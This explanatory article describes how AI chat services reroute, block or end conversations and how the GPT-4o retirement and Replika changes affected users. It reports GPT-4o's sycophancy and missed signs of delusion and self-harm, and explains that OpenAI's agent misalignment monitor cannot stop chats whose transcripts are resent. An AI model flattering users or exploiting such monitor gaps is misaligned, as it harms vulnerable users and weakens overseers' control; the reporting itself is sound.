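# When an AI provider switches the model or ends the chat, and what users are told

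## How a chat service can change or end a conversation

An AI chat service is an online product in which a person types messages and a large language model writes the replies. A large language model is a program that has learned to write from very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, and Claude, from its rival Anthropic, are among the best-known services. The company behind such a service runs several models at once and releases new ones every few months, although the user sees what looks like one continuous conversation with one partner. The company can change which model answers, restrict what a model will do, or stop the exchange, sometimes halfway through a reply.

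Since 2023, companies have done each of these things while people were using their products. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end a chat, and in 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with invisible limits on AI development work. Some affected users were warned, some saw a label on the reply, and some got no notice.

### From the user's screen to the model and back

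A provider is a company that runs a model and serves it to others. Often the provider also makes the app, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. In other products, a business called an operator builds on the provider's model. The operator might be a bank with a help desk or a maker of companion characters. Anthropic distinguishes "the operators who build on our API" from end users in Claude's constitution, its statement of how the model should behave. An API, or application programming interface, lets the operator's software send the provider a request in a fixed format and receive a structured answer.

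When a user sends a message, the app combines it with a system prompt (standing instructions that the user normally does not see), the earlier turns of the chat, and perhaps files or saved notes about the user. Before the provider receives anything, the operator can switch to a different model from the one the user chose in the model picker, change the instructions, filter the message or close the chat. Some operators also send their traffic through a gateway, a service that passes requests on to several providers' models. OpenRouter, one such gateway, favours the cheapest host by default and tries others if that one fails (Schmalbach, *Model Routing as a Trust Problem*, 2026).

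The model name in a request does not always determine which version answers. A snapshot is one fixed version, which OpenAI's developer reference page *chat-latest* describes as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". An alias is a name that can point to different versions over time. For example, "chat-latest" is an alias for the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records that it moved to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. An operator who put that name into a product in July would have had the model change three times by December without editing the code.

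The router, if the service has one, comes next. This software decides which model answers each message. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the document that reports the model's tests and safeguards at release, describes one such router. The router chooses between a fast model and a slower one that reasons at length, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools the task needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI keeps training the router on signals from use, including when people switch models by hand. Once a user reaches a usage limit, "mini" versions of the models answer the remaining questions.

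Chat services also use safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that read requests or outputs and flag the ones they score as risky, either before the model has written anything or while the reply is appearing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks on Claude Fable models cover saved memory, connected services, web search results and files, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

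The model then writes its reply. It may decline in its own words, which the software treats as an ordinary answer, or end the conversation if the provider has given it a tool to do so. When the model works as an agent, editing files or sending data on the user's behalf, a separate monitor may track its actions. OpenAI runs one for its Astra models. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that the monitor stops a conversation when it detects signs that the agent has misunderstood its instructions, for instance when the agent handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Finally, the operator's app controls how much of the provider's structured answer appears on the screen.

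### What an intervention can do

The lightest intervention changes the model for a single message, and the next message may go back to the usual one. When OpenAI began sending sensitive or emotional ChatGPT messages to other models, heise online reported in *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* that the switch could happen mid-conversation without the user noticing.

A switch can also last for the rest of the chat. This is common with a fallback, where the service re-runs a blocked or failed request on another, usually less capable, model. After a fallback in Claude's own apps, the model picker stays on the replacement until the user changes it back. Operators who use the API must turn fallback on themselves, and can either accept Anthropic's recommended replacement or name up to three models of their own. After a fallback, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the system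 stores which model served the conversation for about an hour and sends later messages straight to that model. This keeps the operator from paying on each turn for an attempt that the classifier would predictably block again.

A provider can also change a model's behaviour without changing its name, by rewriting the system prompt, giving the model less computing time, adjusting a classifier or retraining the model. If nobody tells the users, this is a silent change. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) uses the term "silent update" and includes undisclosed changes to routing and classifiers as well as to the model. Users can sometimes detect hidden text from their bills, because providers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) sent several models the question "What is today's date?" with no system prompt, and was billed for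 12 input tokens with GPT-4o and 1,247 with Grok 4.7. Most of the extra tokens came from stored text that was identical on every call. Parikh could not read this text or tell whether it was added by Grok's maker or by OpenRouter, which carried the calls.

Blocking withholds the reply. The Claude API returns a block as a normal response, not an error, with the stop reason "refusal" and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio". If part of the reply has already appeared, Anthropic tells developers to discard it. Some blocks, including those on attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, have no fallback.

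Closing a conversation goes further, because the user cannot rephrase and carry on. OpenAI's monitor can either pause a chat or end it. If it pauses the chat, the user can read its findings and, in some cases, let the agent continue. The user cannot resume a chat that the monitor has ended, and gets no detailed explanation on mobile or under a zero-data-retention agreement.

The widest interventions affect all users at once. A provider can retire a model, which permanently withdraws it from a product, or suspend it, which removes it temporarily. Providers usually set a date for retirement. For example, OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company told developers on 2 June 2026 that three older image models would be removed from the API on 1 December.

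### Who acts, and for what reason

Most interventions come from the provider, which controls the router, the classifiers and the list of available models. The most common reasons are cost and capacity. A small model is cheaper to run than a large one, and a busy service needs somewhere to send excess requests. Providers also intervene for safety, because a conversation may harm the user or the user may be trying to harm someone else. Operators intervene for the same reasons and for others, such as following app store rules or protecting a brand's reputation.

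A model can act on its own only where the provider allows it. Anthropic said it let Claude end some chats out of concern for the model's possible welfare, since it might have interests that abuse could harm. Governments act through the provider by ordering it to restrict or withdraw a model, as one did with Claude Fable 5 in 2026.

Users may be unable to tell these motives apart, since a crowded server and a suspicion of misuse can produce the same weaker answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, paying customers complained that a much smaller model was answering them. Someone who appeared to be on OpenAI's staff replied that the company may limit access to some models because of "account activity", even on a paid plan, and that it could not give details of the checks.

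### Why another model can carry on the same chat

A language model keeps no memory of a conversation between messages. In the standard arrangement, which Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls "stateless", the app sends the whole transcript with every new message, and the model reads all of it before replying. The earlier replies in that transcript can have come from a different model. Anthropic is testing a version in which its servers hold the transcript for a few minutes, so the app sends only what is new.

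In an invented example, a pharmacy student named Lena is revising in a study app that an operator has built on a strong model. Over two turns, the model explains how a group of plant poisons acts on the heart, makes a dry joke about foxgloves and offers her a ten-question quiz. In her third message she asks about one toxin, and a classifier blocks the request. The operator has set up a fallback, so the provider sends an older model the system prompt, Lena's three messages and the first model's two replies. The older model treats those replies as its own. It answers her, begins the quiz and refers back to the foxgloves. But it makes no jokes, its explanations are twice as long, and its fourth quiz question is nearly the same as its first. Lena can tell that her tutor has become duller, but she knows why only if the operator's app displays the switch.

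Lena's quiz repeated a question because the second model could not read the first model's private reasoning, where it might have planned all ten questions. Many models reason this way before they answer. On Claude's API, the reasoning is included in the transcript in "thinking blocks", but a model can read only some other models' blocks. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, none of the permitted fallback models can read the blocks of the model whose request the classifier stopped. The original model can read them again if the user returns to it, but the message that triggered the classifier is still in the transcript and may trigger it again. Anthropic suggests editing that message first.

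The same design makes it hard for a provider to close a conversation over an API. If each request arrives as a complete transcript, the operator can send the transcript again, and the provider has no simple way to recognise the chat it stopped. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system with this limitation. The system blocks further turns only where the request uses a feature that lets OpenAI recognise a continuation. For other requests through the same interface, it can raise an alert but does not stop the chat.

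### Where a notice can appear

| Place | Who sees it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Before the event | Whoever receives the announcement | OpenAI gave developers six months' warning of the image models' removal |
| In the chat or on the reply | The user | Claude's apps announce a fallback and label the reply with the model that wrote it |
| In a setting | A user who opens the menu | A Claude user can turn automatic switching off, and a blocked message then pauses the chat |
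| In an API field | The operator's software | The Claude API names the model that produced the reply |
| In a help page, changelog or system card | Anyone who goes looking | OpenAI describes its router and the "mini" models |
| Nowhere | Nobody outside the company | A provider changes a classifier and publishes nothing |

A notice in an API field goes to the operator, and users learn of it only if the operator tells them. The operator's software can also miss the notice. When a classifier stops a Claude reply partway through a live stream, the first field has already been sent with the name of the model the operator requested, and the replacement model's name comes later in the stream. A program that records only the first field will therefore log the wrong model.

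Abraham and Bucknall examined nine providers and found that none lets outsiders check whether the system answering an API call is the one covered by the published safety tests. None of the seven that run both an API and a chat app discloses which dated snapshot of the model the app uses. Schmalbach surveyed eight platforms and serving systems and found that some have fields for the speed tier, the fallback model or web searches, but none provides a single record of how a given answer was produced.

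### Why asking the model its name settles little

A user who suspects a switch may ask the model what it is. The model cannot inspect the server it runs on or the learned numbers it consists of. Its answer comes from its training text, the system prompt and the conversation so far. After a switch, the transcript may still contain a reply that gives the previous model's name, and the new model may repeat that name.

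In *Claude Opus shows as "Claude Sonnet 4" when asked about model identity*, a complaint on Google's developer forum, the user ihssmaheel had selected Claude Opus 4.5 in Google's coding tool Antigravity. When asked which model it was, the tool named a different Claude model, and ihssmaheel suspected faulty routing. Someone who had asked Antigravity the same question and got "I'm Antigravity" replied that models often guess their version unless their instructions contain it.

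Many models sometimes misidentify themselves, but most do so rarely. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a 2026 survey on the forum LessWrong, tested 102 models without a system prompt and found that more than a third named some other model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT in one reply and DeepSeek in another. A later survey of 190 models, *Who do LLMs self-identify as*, found that about 60% gave a wrong name at least once, though the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. Indirect questions produce more false answers. *STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) hid the question inside stories, puzzles and pictures, and found that models claimed a false identity outright at rates from 0% to 82%, depending on the model.

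A correct name also proves little, because anyone who controls the system prompt can tell the model which name to give. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested three models from Google, Mistral and Alibaba by telling them they were LLaMA, made by Meta. All three then identified themselves much less reliably, although a model occasionally contradicted the instruction.

A model's word choices are harder to fake than its name. Parikh asked 94 models for one-word answers to requests such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each model gave each word. Forty answers were then enough to identify the exact model 92.5% of the time. The method requires a stored profile of every candidate, and a system prompt lowered its accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points, so it suits an auditor with API access better than a person using a chat app.

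## The removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI released it in May 2024 and removed it from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025, but reversed the decision a day later. The company removed it again in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested both removals under the hashtag #keep4o, and several researchers collected their posts, so there is quantitative data on the protest as well as anecdotes.

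### Removed in a day, restored within a week

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o. Each account lost the old models when it received GPT-5. The developer Simon Willison quotes OpenAI's release note in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025). According to the note, when users reopened existing conversations, GPT-4o chats would continue in GPT-5, chats with the reasoning model o3 in GPT-5-Thinking, and chats with o3-pro in GPT-5-Pro. Developers could still use the old models through the API. Wu recounts that OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch broadcast.

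Complaints filled a Reddit thread where OpenAI staff were taking questions. One user whom Willison quotes accepted that GPT-5 might be better for coding, but relied on GPT-4o for "creative collaboration, emotional nuance, roleplay". The day after the launch Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers and that the company "will watch usage to determine how long to support it". On 12 August Altman announced that the model was back in the picker for all paying users; free users did not get it back. He added: "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice."

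### The router that came with GPT-5

GPT-5 also changed model selection in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described GPT-5 as "a single auto-switching system", in which a router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model. Previously, users had to choose from a list of names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Willison points out that many never changed the default and so never saw what the newer models could do. With the router, free users who had never heard of reasoning models could get one for questions that needed it. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking manually.

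But the router made ChatGPT less predictable, because the same person could get a much better or worse answer depending on which model it chose. Anand Chowdhary, who co-founded a sales software company, told Fortune (2025), "When routing hits, it feels like magic. When it whiffs, it feels broken." Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, believed but could not confirm that the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models. The Decoder reported that some users suspected OpenAI of sending expensive requests to cheaper models to save money, and that OpenAI had at first sharply cut paying customers' allowance of reasoning requests.

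OpenAI told users that it had fixed faults in the routing, and it raised the usage limits. It also let users see which model had written a reply, but only by hovering over the "Regenerate" button. The disclosure did not explain why the router had picked that model.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI withdrew the router from the Free plan and the $5-a-month Go plan. OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was "removing automatic model switching for reasoning in ChatGPT", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. These users then got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest model in its series and the cheapest to run, unless they selected a reasoning model themselves. Wired, which broke the story, put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions and described the release notes as a "low-profile blog" in a report that AI News reposted as *OpenAI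 Rolls Back ChatGPT’s Model Router System for Most Users* (2025). The users least likely to know about reasoning models therefore lost automatic access to them, and few would have seen the notice.

Paying customers kept automatic switching as an option. From 17 March 2026 they could turn on "Auto-switch to Thinking" in a configuration menu, and the setting was already on for anyone whose last chat had used it, according to a copy of OpenAI's announcement in Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). Earlier, in September 2025, OpenAI had begun using the router to move emotional conversations to other models, whichever model the user had picked.

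### Fifteen days' notice

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. It said it had previously restored GPT-4o because some subscribers "needed more time to transition key use cases" and preferred its warmth. It had since worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and given users controls over tone, and considered those improvements sufficient. It also promised to "always be clear about what's changing and when".

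Altman did not say how long "plenty of notice" would be, but OpenAI's other retirements offer a comparison. OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, but it had announced GPT-5's removal in November 2025, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). The dates for the remaining models come from OpenAI's release notes and its list of API deprecations.

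| Model and place | Announced | Withdrawn | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-5 in ChatGPT | November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | About three months |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final removal | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3 in ChatGPT | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
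| chatgpt-4o-latest in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Dated GPT-4o snapshots in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

By this measure OpenAI did not keep the promise. GPT-4o's users got half the notice that GPT-4.5's users got a few months later, and about a sixth of what o3's users got, even though OpenAI had just acknowledged that GPT-4o's users needed time. In the company's defence, Altman had said from the start that the model's future would depend on usage, so anyone who read the August posts closely would have known that its return might not be permanent. The two weeks' notice also gave people time to save their chats and finish projects, which the August removal had not.

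Organisations were given longer access to older models than individual subscribers. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o until 3 April, 64 days after the announcement, inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT set up with a customer's own instructions. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a setting that keeps some older models available to Enterprise and Edu workspaces for a transition period. Individual subscribers' chats were moved to a newer model.

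### The version that stayed in the API

The version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT subscribers knew was about to disappear from other companies' apps too, but OpenAI wrote in the January announcement, "In the API, there are no changes at this time." A subscriber could reasonably have concluded that GPT-4o would remain available in those apps.

The newest dated snapshot of GPT-4o is from 20 November 2024. OpenAI kept updating the model in ChatGPT after that, but developers could reach the updated version only through an alias, chatgpt-4o-latest. In March 2025 the company said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot, but Wu found that it had not done so by August 2026. In November 2025 OpenAI told developers that the alias would close on 17 February 2026, four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. Once it closed, a subscriber who moved to an API-based app to keep GPT-4o would have got a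 version more than a year old, without the later changes. The January announcement was accurate in the narrow sense that it brought no new API changes, but it left out the alias's closure, the API change that mattered most to its readers.

On 14 October 2026 OpenAI gave developers three months' notice that it would also remove the remaining GPT-4o snapshots from the API, on 14 January 2027. The same page sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster timetable. GPT-5.1 got six months' notice, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got three, and OpenAI does not explain the difference on that page.

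### What users said they had lost

The two largest studies of the protest collected posts with the hashtag #keep4o from the social network X. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from 381 accounts in the first nine days, 6 to 14 August 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked whether it contained any of ten themes. Wu covered eight months, up to 31 March 2026, and gathered 61,846 original posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted these posts by theme, by the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o, and by their demands.

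About 13% of the posts in Lai's sample described GPT-4o as part of the writer's work or routine. These users had learned its quirks and built prompts and habits around them, which suddenly lost their value when the model was removed. One had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Others found GPT-5 less creative or unpleasant to work with. Even a more capable model may not make up for the loss, because users have to learn again how to get what they want from it.

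Lai found that 27% of posts were about losing a relationship, twice the share about work and routine, and 6% expressed both. Users mourned a friend or a source of comfort, often one with a name. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote of a companion. For this user, Rui could not move to GPT-5 or to a competitor because Rui's identity depended on GPT-4o. Lai suggests that this is why so few people in the sample talked about leaving for another service. In Wu's much larger sample, too, only 2.3% of posts were mainly about alternatives.

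Work and attachment were often hard to separate. Of the posts that Wu found appealed to personal support or a shared history of working together, 63% also appealed to trust or to the continuity of a relationship. A novelist who has planned three books with the same model could sincerely describe losing it as a loss to their work or as the loss of a relationship.

The balance may also vary between languages. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025, nearly all of them from X. Emotional attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, which contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese sense of self that depends more on relationships, but did not measure this. The coding rules may have widened the gap, because Naito put ambiguous posts into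 the more emotional category and more of the Japanese posts were ambiguous in tone. Naito coded all the posts, with GPT-5 as a second coder, and settled their 27 disagreements alone. The gap is large enough that it would probably remain under another rule, but 150 posts from two days cannot establish a cultural explanation.

The third complaint was about choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one user in Lai's sample wrote. Lai suspected that this complaint had turned private disappointment into a campaign, and tested the idea by searching the posts for set phrases. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 28% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 15% of the others. They were not clearly more likely to mention friendship or grief. The increase in language about rights or consent was limited to posts that described the change as "forced", "imposed" or something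 similar, where 16 of 31 used it. Among posts that mentioned losing a choice without such strong words, 6 of 41 did, no higher a rate than in the rest of the sample.

Lai calls the jump suggestive and describes the results as associations, but makes a stronger claim in the abstract, calling the loss of choice "a key catalyst". The test cannot support that causal claim, because someone who writes that a change was "forced" on them is already complaining about consent, so it is unsurprising that the same post mentions rights. The posts do establish that many users objected to how OpenAI made the decision, separately from their opinion of GPT-5.

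Wu found a similar pattern in users' demands, which appeared in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these posts, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility for its decisions, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o. They made other demands without asking for the model in 15,947 posts, and asked only for the model in 5,132. In about a fifth of the posts, users objected to changes in the model's behavior, including routing, and in another fifth they wanted more control over which model they used. Only 12% of the posts included requests for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or an adequate replacement, and 1% included requests for compensation or another remedy.

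Advance notice did not calm the protest either. Posting peaked around the February retirement, which OpenAI had announced, rather than in August, when the removal took everyone by surprise. By February the movement had had six months to organise and had other quarrels with the company, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much worse the protest would have been without warning. Still, if surprise had been the main grievance, February should have been quieter than August.

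### How far to trust the numbers

Wu's percentages depend on how accurately GPT-4o mini coded the posts. So far Wu has checked only the coding of reasons, not themes or demands, on a sample of 200 posts. One person who had no part in writing the categories coded the sample independently, and Wu compared that person's codes with the majority result from five language models. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 when two coders agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree.

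| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason | Agreement between human and models (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of a relationship | 37% | 0.62 |
| Style and quality of replies | 31% | 0.58 |
| Users' rights and a legitimate decision | 29% | 0.59 |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% | 0.80 |
| Public value and ethics | 25% | 0.73 |
| Personal support and shared history of work | 11% | 0.52 |

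The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could have two reasons. Agreement is moderate to good, which is enough to conclude that all these reasons except the last were common, but not to rank those in the middle of the table, where the shares are a few points apart. The test compares the person's labels with those of a group of models, not with GPT-4o mini's own, so GPT-4o mini's error rate is unknown. Nearly a quarter of the posts fitted none of the eight themes, and 60% gave no reason.

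Even if the coding were perfect, the samples would include only people who chose to post. People who preferred GPT-5, or never noticed the change, had no reason to write #keep4o. The average account in Wu's sample posted almost ten times, and ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. The studies therefore describe the arguments of a committed group and cannot be used to estimate what share of GPT-4o's users felt this way. Wu and Lai both acknowledge this limitation, and Lai adds that people may exaggerate grief or anger for an audience.

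For *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou collected 668,063 Reddit posts dated October 2022 to December 2025. They took the posts from 20 forums about AI products instead of searching for the hashtag. They used a language model to classify the posts as positive, negative or neutral, and it did well when checked against 150 posts that three people had labelled. They then compared the periods before and after each model's release.

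GPT-5 had the worst reception of any OpenAI release. The share of negative posts rose by 10.3 percentage points and the share of positive ones fell by 3.5. Posts about OpenAI had been growing more negative for three years, but only by about a tenth of a point per week, far too slowly to account for the jump. Users don't resent every new model, as the share of negative posts fell by 10.5 points after Anthropic released Claude 4. After GPT-5, complaints rose about removed features, forced upgrades, poorer performance and inconsistent behaviour. Most of this receded when GPT-5.1 came out in November, though Rahimzadeh and colleagues did not see much enthusiasm.

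So the discontent of August 2025 extended well beyond posts using the hashtag. But the Reddit figures cannot separate the effect of losing GPT-4o from the effects of the faulty router and the tighter limits, which arrived in the same week. Reddit's AI forums also attract enthusiasts, and the data end before GPT-4o's final retirement.

### Whether the newer models showed less empathy

Many protesters said the newer models were cold or had lost their empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested that claim on the models' replies. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scripts of ten user messages each, in which a user in distress, or one attached to an AI companion, gradually puts more pressure on the model. The scripts include a panic attack, suicidal thoughts, a lonely pensioner and a 17-year-old who has self-harmed. GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini each answered every script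 five times, giving 2,100 replies in total. Another language model scored each reply from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

Average empathy scores were 8.73 for GPT-4o, 8.80 for o4-mini and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini, differences small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising a crisis, with the average score rising from 8.41 for GPT-4o to 9.20 for GPT-5-mini, but worse at holding back from risky advice, where the average fell from 9.70 to 9.28.

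The two models differed much more at particular moments than on average. When the 17-year-old began to talk about self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6, and in two of five runs it missed the danger in those early messages. GPT-5-mini's score never fell below 7.8 in that conversation. GPT-4o did better in the panic attack script, scoring 9.68 for safe advice, such as seeing a doctor, against 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

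Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook this shift for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's replies varied more, so people remembered its best moments and did not notice its failures. No users took part in the study, so this explanation is a guess. It also fits the data poorly, because o4-mini varied the most in empathy of the three models but has no comparable following. Keeman and Keeman respond that few people used o4-mini for conversation.

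There are also good reasons to be cautious about the main result. All three models averaged almost 9 out of 10 for empathy, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The scoring tool belongs to a company that one of the Keemans founded, and nobody has yet checked its scores against those of human clinicians. Keeman and Keeman cite research in which apologetic wording could shift a language model's safety judgements by up to 98%. They tested the models through the API, with a short system prompt and no memory of earlier chats. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and ChatGPT did not move subscribers' GPT-4o chats to it after the retirement.

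The study is therefore decent evidence against the claim that newer models write less empathetic replies to people in distress. It does not test most of what the protesters said they valued, because a fixed script cannot show whether a model remembers a year of shared jokes, writes in a style someone likes, or is still the Rui a user knew.

### The reasons OpenAI gave and the ones it left out

In January OpenAI said it was retiring GPT-4o because the newer models now had the qualities that people missed and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Only paying customers could select GPT-4o, so if the 0.1% refers to everyone who uses ChatGPT, the share among people who had the option was higher. With 700 million users, 0.1% would be about 700,000 people. Keeping a model running for a small minority does cost money and staff time, but low use does not show that the remaining users would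 find the replacement adequate. They had had access to the newer models for months and still picked GPT-4o.

OpenAI did not mention safety in that announcement, although it had criticised GPT-4o on those grounds before. In April 2025 it had withdrawn an update that made the model sycophantic, or too flattering. Just before GPT-5's launch it wrote, in a post that Willison quotes, that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Later in August it listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements, as Wu notes. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon.

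Some critics saw the protest as a sign of a fault in the model. In one version, reported by VentureBeat, GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to prevent its retirement. Naito argues that once many people are attached to a model, any later change feels like the loss of a companion, so a provider that waits will find it harder to fix a real fault. Naito recommends gradual rollouts and short periods in which the old and new models run side by side.

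The argument has some merit, because devotion to a product does not prove that the product is good for its users. But it also treats every objection as further evidence against the person who objects, and it does not apply to the novelist or the business owner who only wanted a working tool back. In about 13% of the posts with demands in Wu's sample, the writers asked people to stop portraying GPT-4o's users as addicted, deluded or fake. Tests of what the model does in a crisis are better evidence, and on crisis behaviour Keeman and Keeman's results, despite their limits, support retiring the model.

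If safety was part of the reason, OpenAI's conduct was inconsistent. It kept selling access to GPT-4o for six months after restoring it, let business customers keep it until April and left it in the API for another year. Concern about lonely or distressed people using a consumer app could explain some of that, and could also have justified short notice. But the reason OpenAI gave its subscribers was low use, which did not require short notice.

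## Companion apps that changed or closed their characters

Some GPT-4o users had turned a general-purpose assistant into a companion, but companion apps sell that relationship as their product. Users create or choose a character and talk to it, often for months, as a friend or partner. Three such apps have changed their characters or ended chats with them for some or all users. Replika changed how its characters behaved in February 2023 without warning. Soulmate AI closed later that year, after giving users notice. In autumn 2025, Character.AI gave users under 18 four weeks' notice that it would end their open-ended chats.

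### Replika removes erotic role-play

Replika's subscribers paid $19.99 a month, or $299.99 for life, for features that let them make their character a partner or spouse and engage in erotic role-play. Roughly half of users were in a romantic relationship with their character. On 3 February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator told Replika to stop handling Italian users' data immediately because children could reportedly reach sexual content in the app. The regulator gave the company 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue.

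Replika then tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play in every country without alerting users, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024). People found out in the middle of their chats, when a character that used to flirt back replied "let's change the subject". They did not know why the character had changed or how long the change would last. Free users, who had never had the feature, also wrote that their Replika's personality had changed. The company may have adjusted its filters several more times. Users called their companions "cold", "hollow" and "lobotomized", according to *“Death” of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how relationships with AI companions end. Reddit moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

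On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Replika's parent company Luka let only users who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version, which included erotic role-play. Its chief executive said the company had to "give them their partners back exactly the way they were".

The Italian deadline explains why Luka acted quickly, but not why it didn't tell users, which it could easily have done with a message in the app. American regulators put no pressure on Luka to act or to tell users. They treated companion apps as "general wellness" products and left them unregulated, and laws on companion chatbots came later.

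### Whether it was still the same companion

De Freitas and colleagues propose that losing a feature can cause something like grief because users keep track of whether the character is still the same individual, as people do with a relative who has dementia. Earlier research on such families found that changes in someone's morals or personality make them seem like a different person more than memory loss does. A Replika that begins to reject its user has changed in this way, even if it still remembers the user's birthday.

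Two surveys measured how attached users were to Replika. In the first, 101 people recruited from Replika forums on Reddit rated eight relationships. On average, they felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a family member. In the second, 120 users imagined permanently losing different things. Their expected mourning averaged 64 out of 100 for Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They expected to mourn Replika more than a favourite app, but to be just as disappointed at losing either. Both samples came from fan communities, and Replika's chief executive helped to recruit the second, so casual users are probably underrepresented.

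To study the real event, De Freitas and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts by 3,784 users from January and February 2023, using language models to sort them by sentiment and emotion. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterwards, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Many of the posts that seemed joyful were ironic, nostalgic or about ways round the filter. The negative share of all posts rose by 11 percentage points, whereas it had fallen by one point over the same weeks of 2022. This difference between the years has an effect size (Cohen's d) of 1.84, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect.

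The evidence on mental health is weaker. Posts containing phrases such as "I want to die" or "I feel alone" rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%, but the count depends on a word list and covers people who chose to write on the forum during a crisis. Two of the researchers also read 100 posts that the software had labelled as sad, and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 tied it to the loss of the writer's Replika. The data stop at the end of February, so they cannot show whether people felt better once Luka restored the old version.

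An experiment tested that remedy on an imagined update. The analysis covered 320 users of various companion apps, most of whom saw their companion as a friend. Half read that after an update their companion had turned cold and rejected their attempts to spend time together. The other half read that nothing had changed. In each group, some also read that they could go back to the earlier version.

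| Imagined update | Average mourning, no way back | Average mourning, with a way back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | 51 | 39 |

The offer of a way back reduced mourning for the cold companion by 12 points (d = 0.44), a moderate effect, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. Among participants whose companion had not changed, the same offer increased mourning, perhaps because it made them suspect a hidden difference. Participants who read about the cold companion were also much more likely to feel that the original had gone. Even with a way back, they scored 70 out of 100 for this feeling, against 23 for those whose companion was unchanged (d = 1.99). In a statistical model, the feeling accounted for about 31 points of extra mourning. The experiment shows that the described change caused the reported grief, but the model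 is weaker evidence that this feeling explains why, because participants answered the questions about identity and mourning on the same page.

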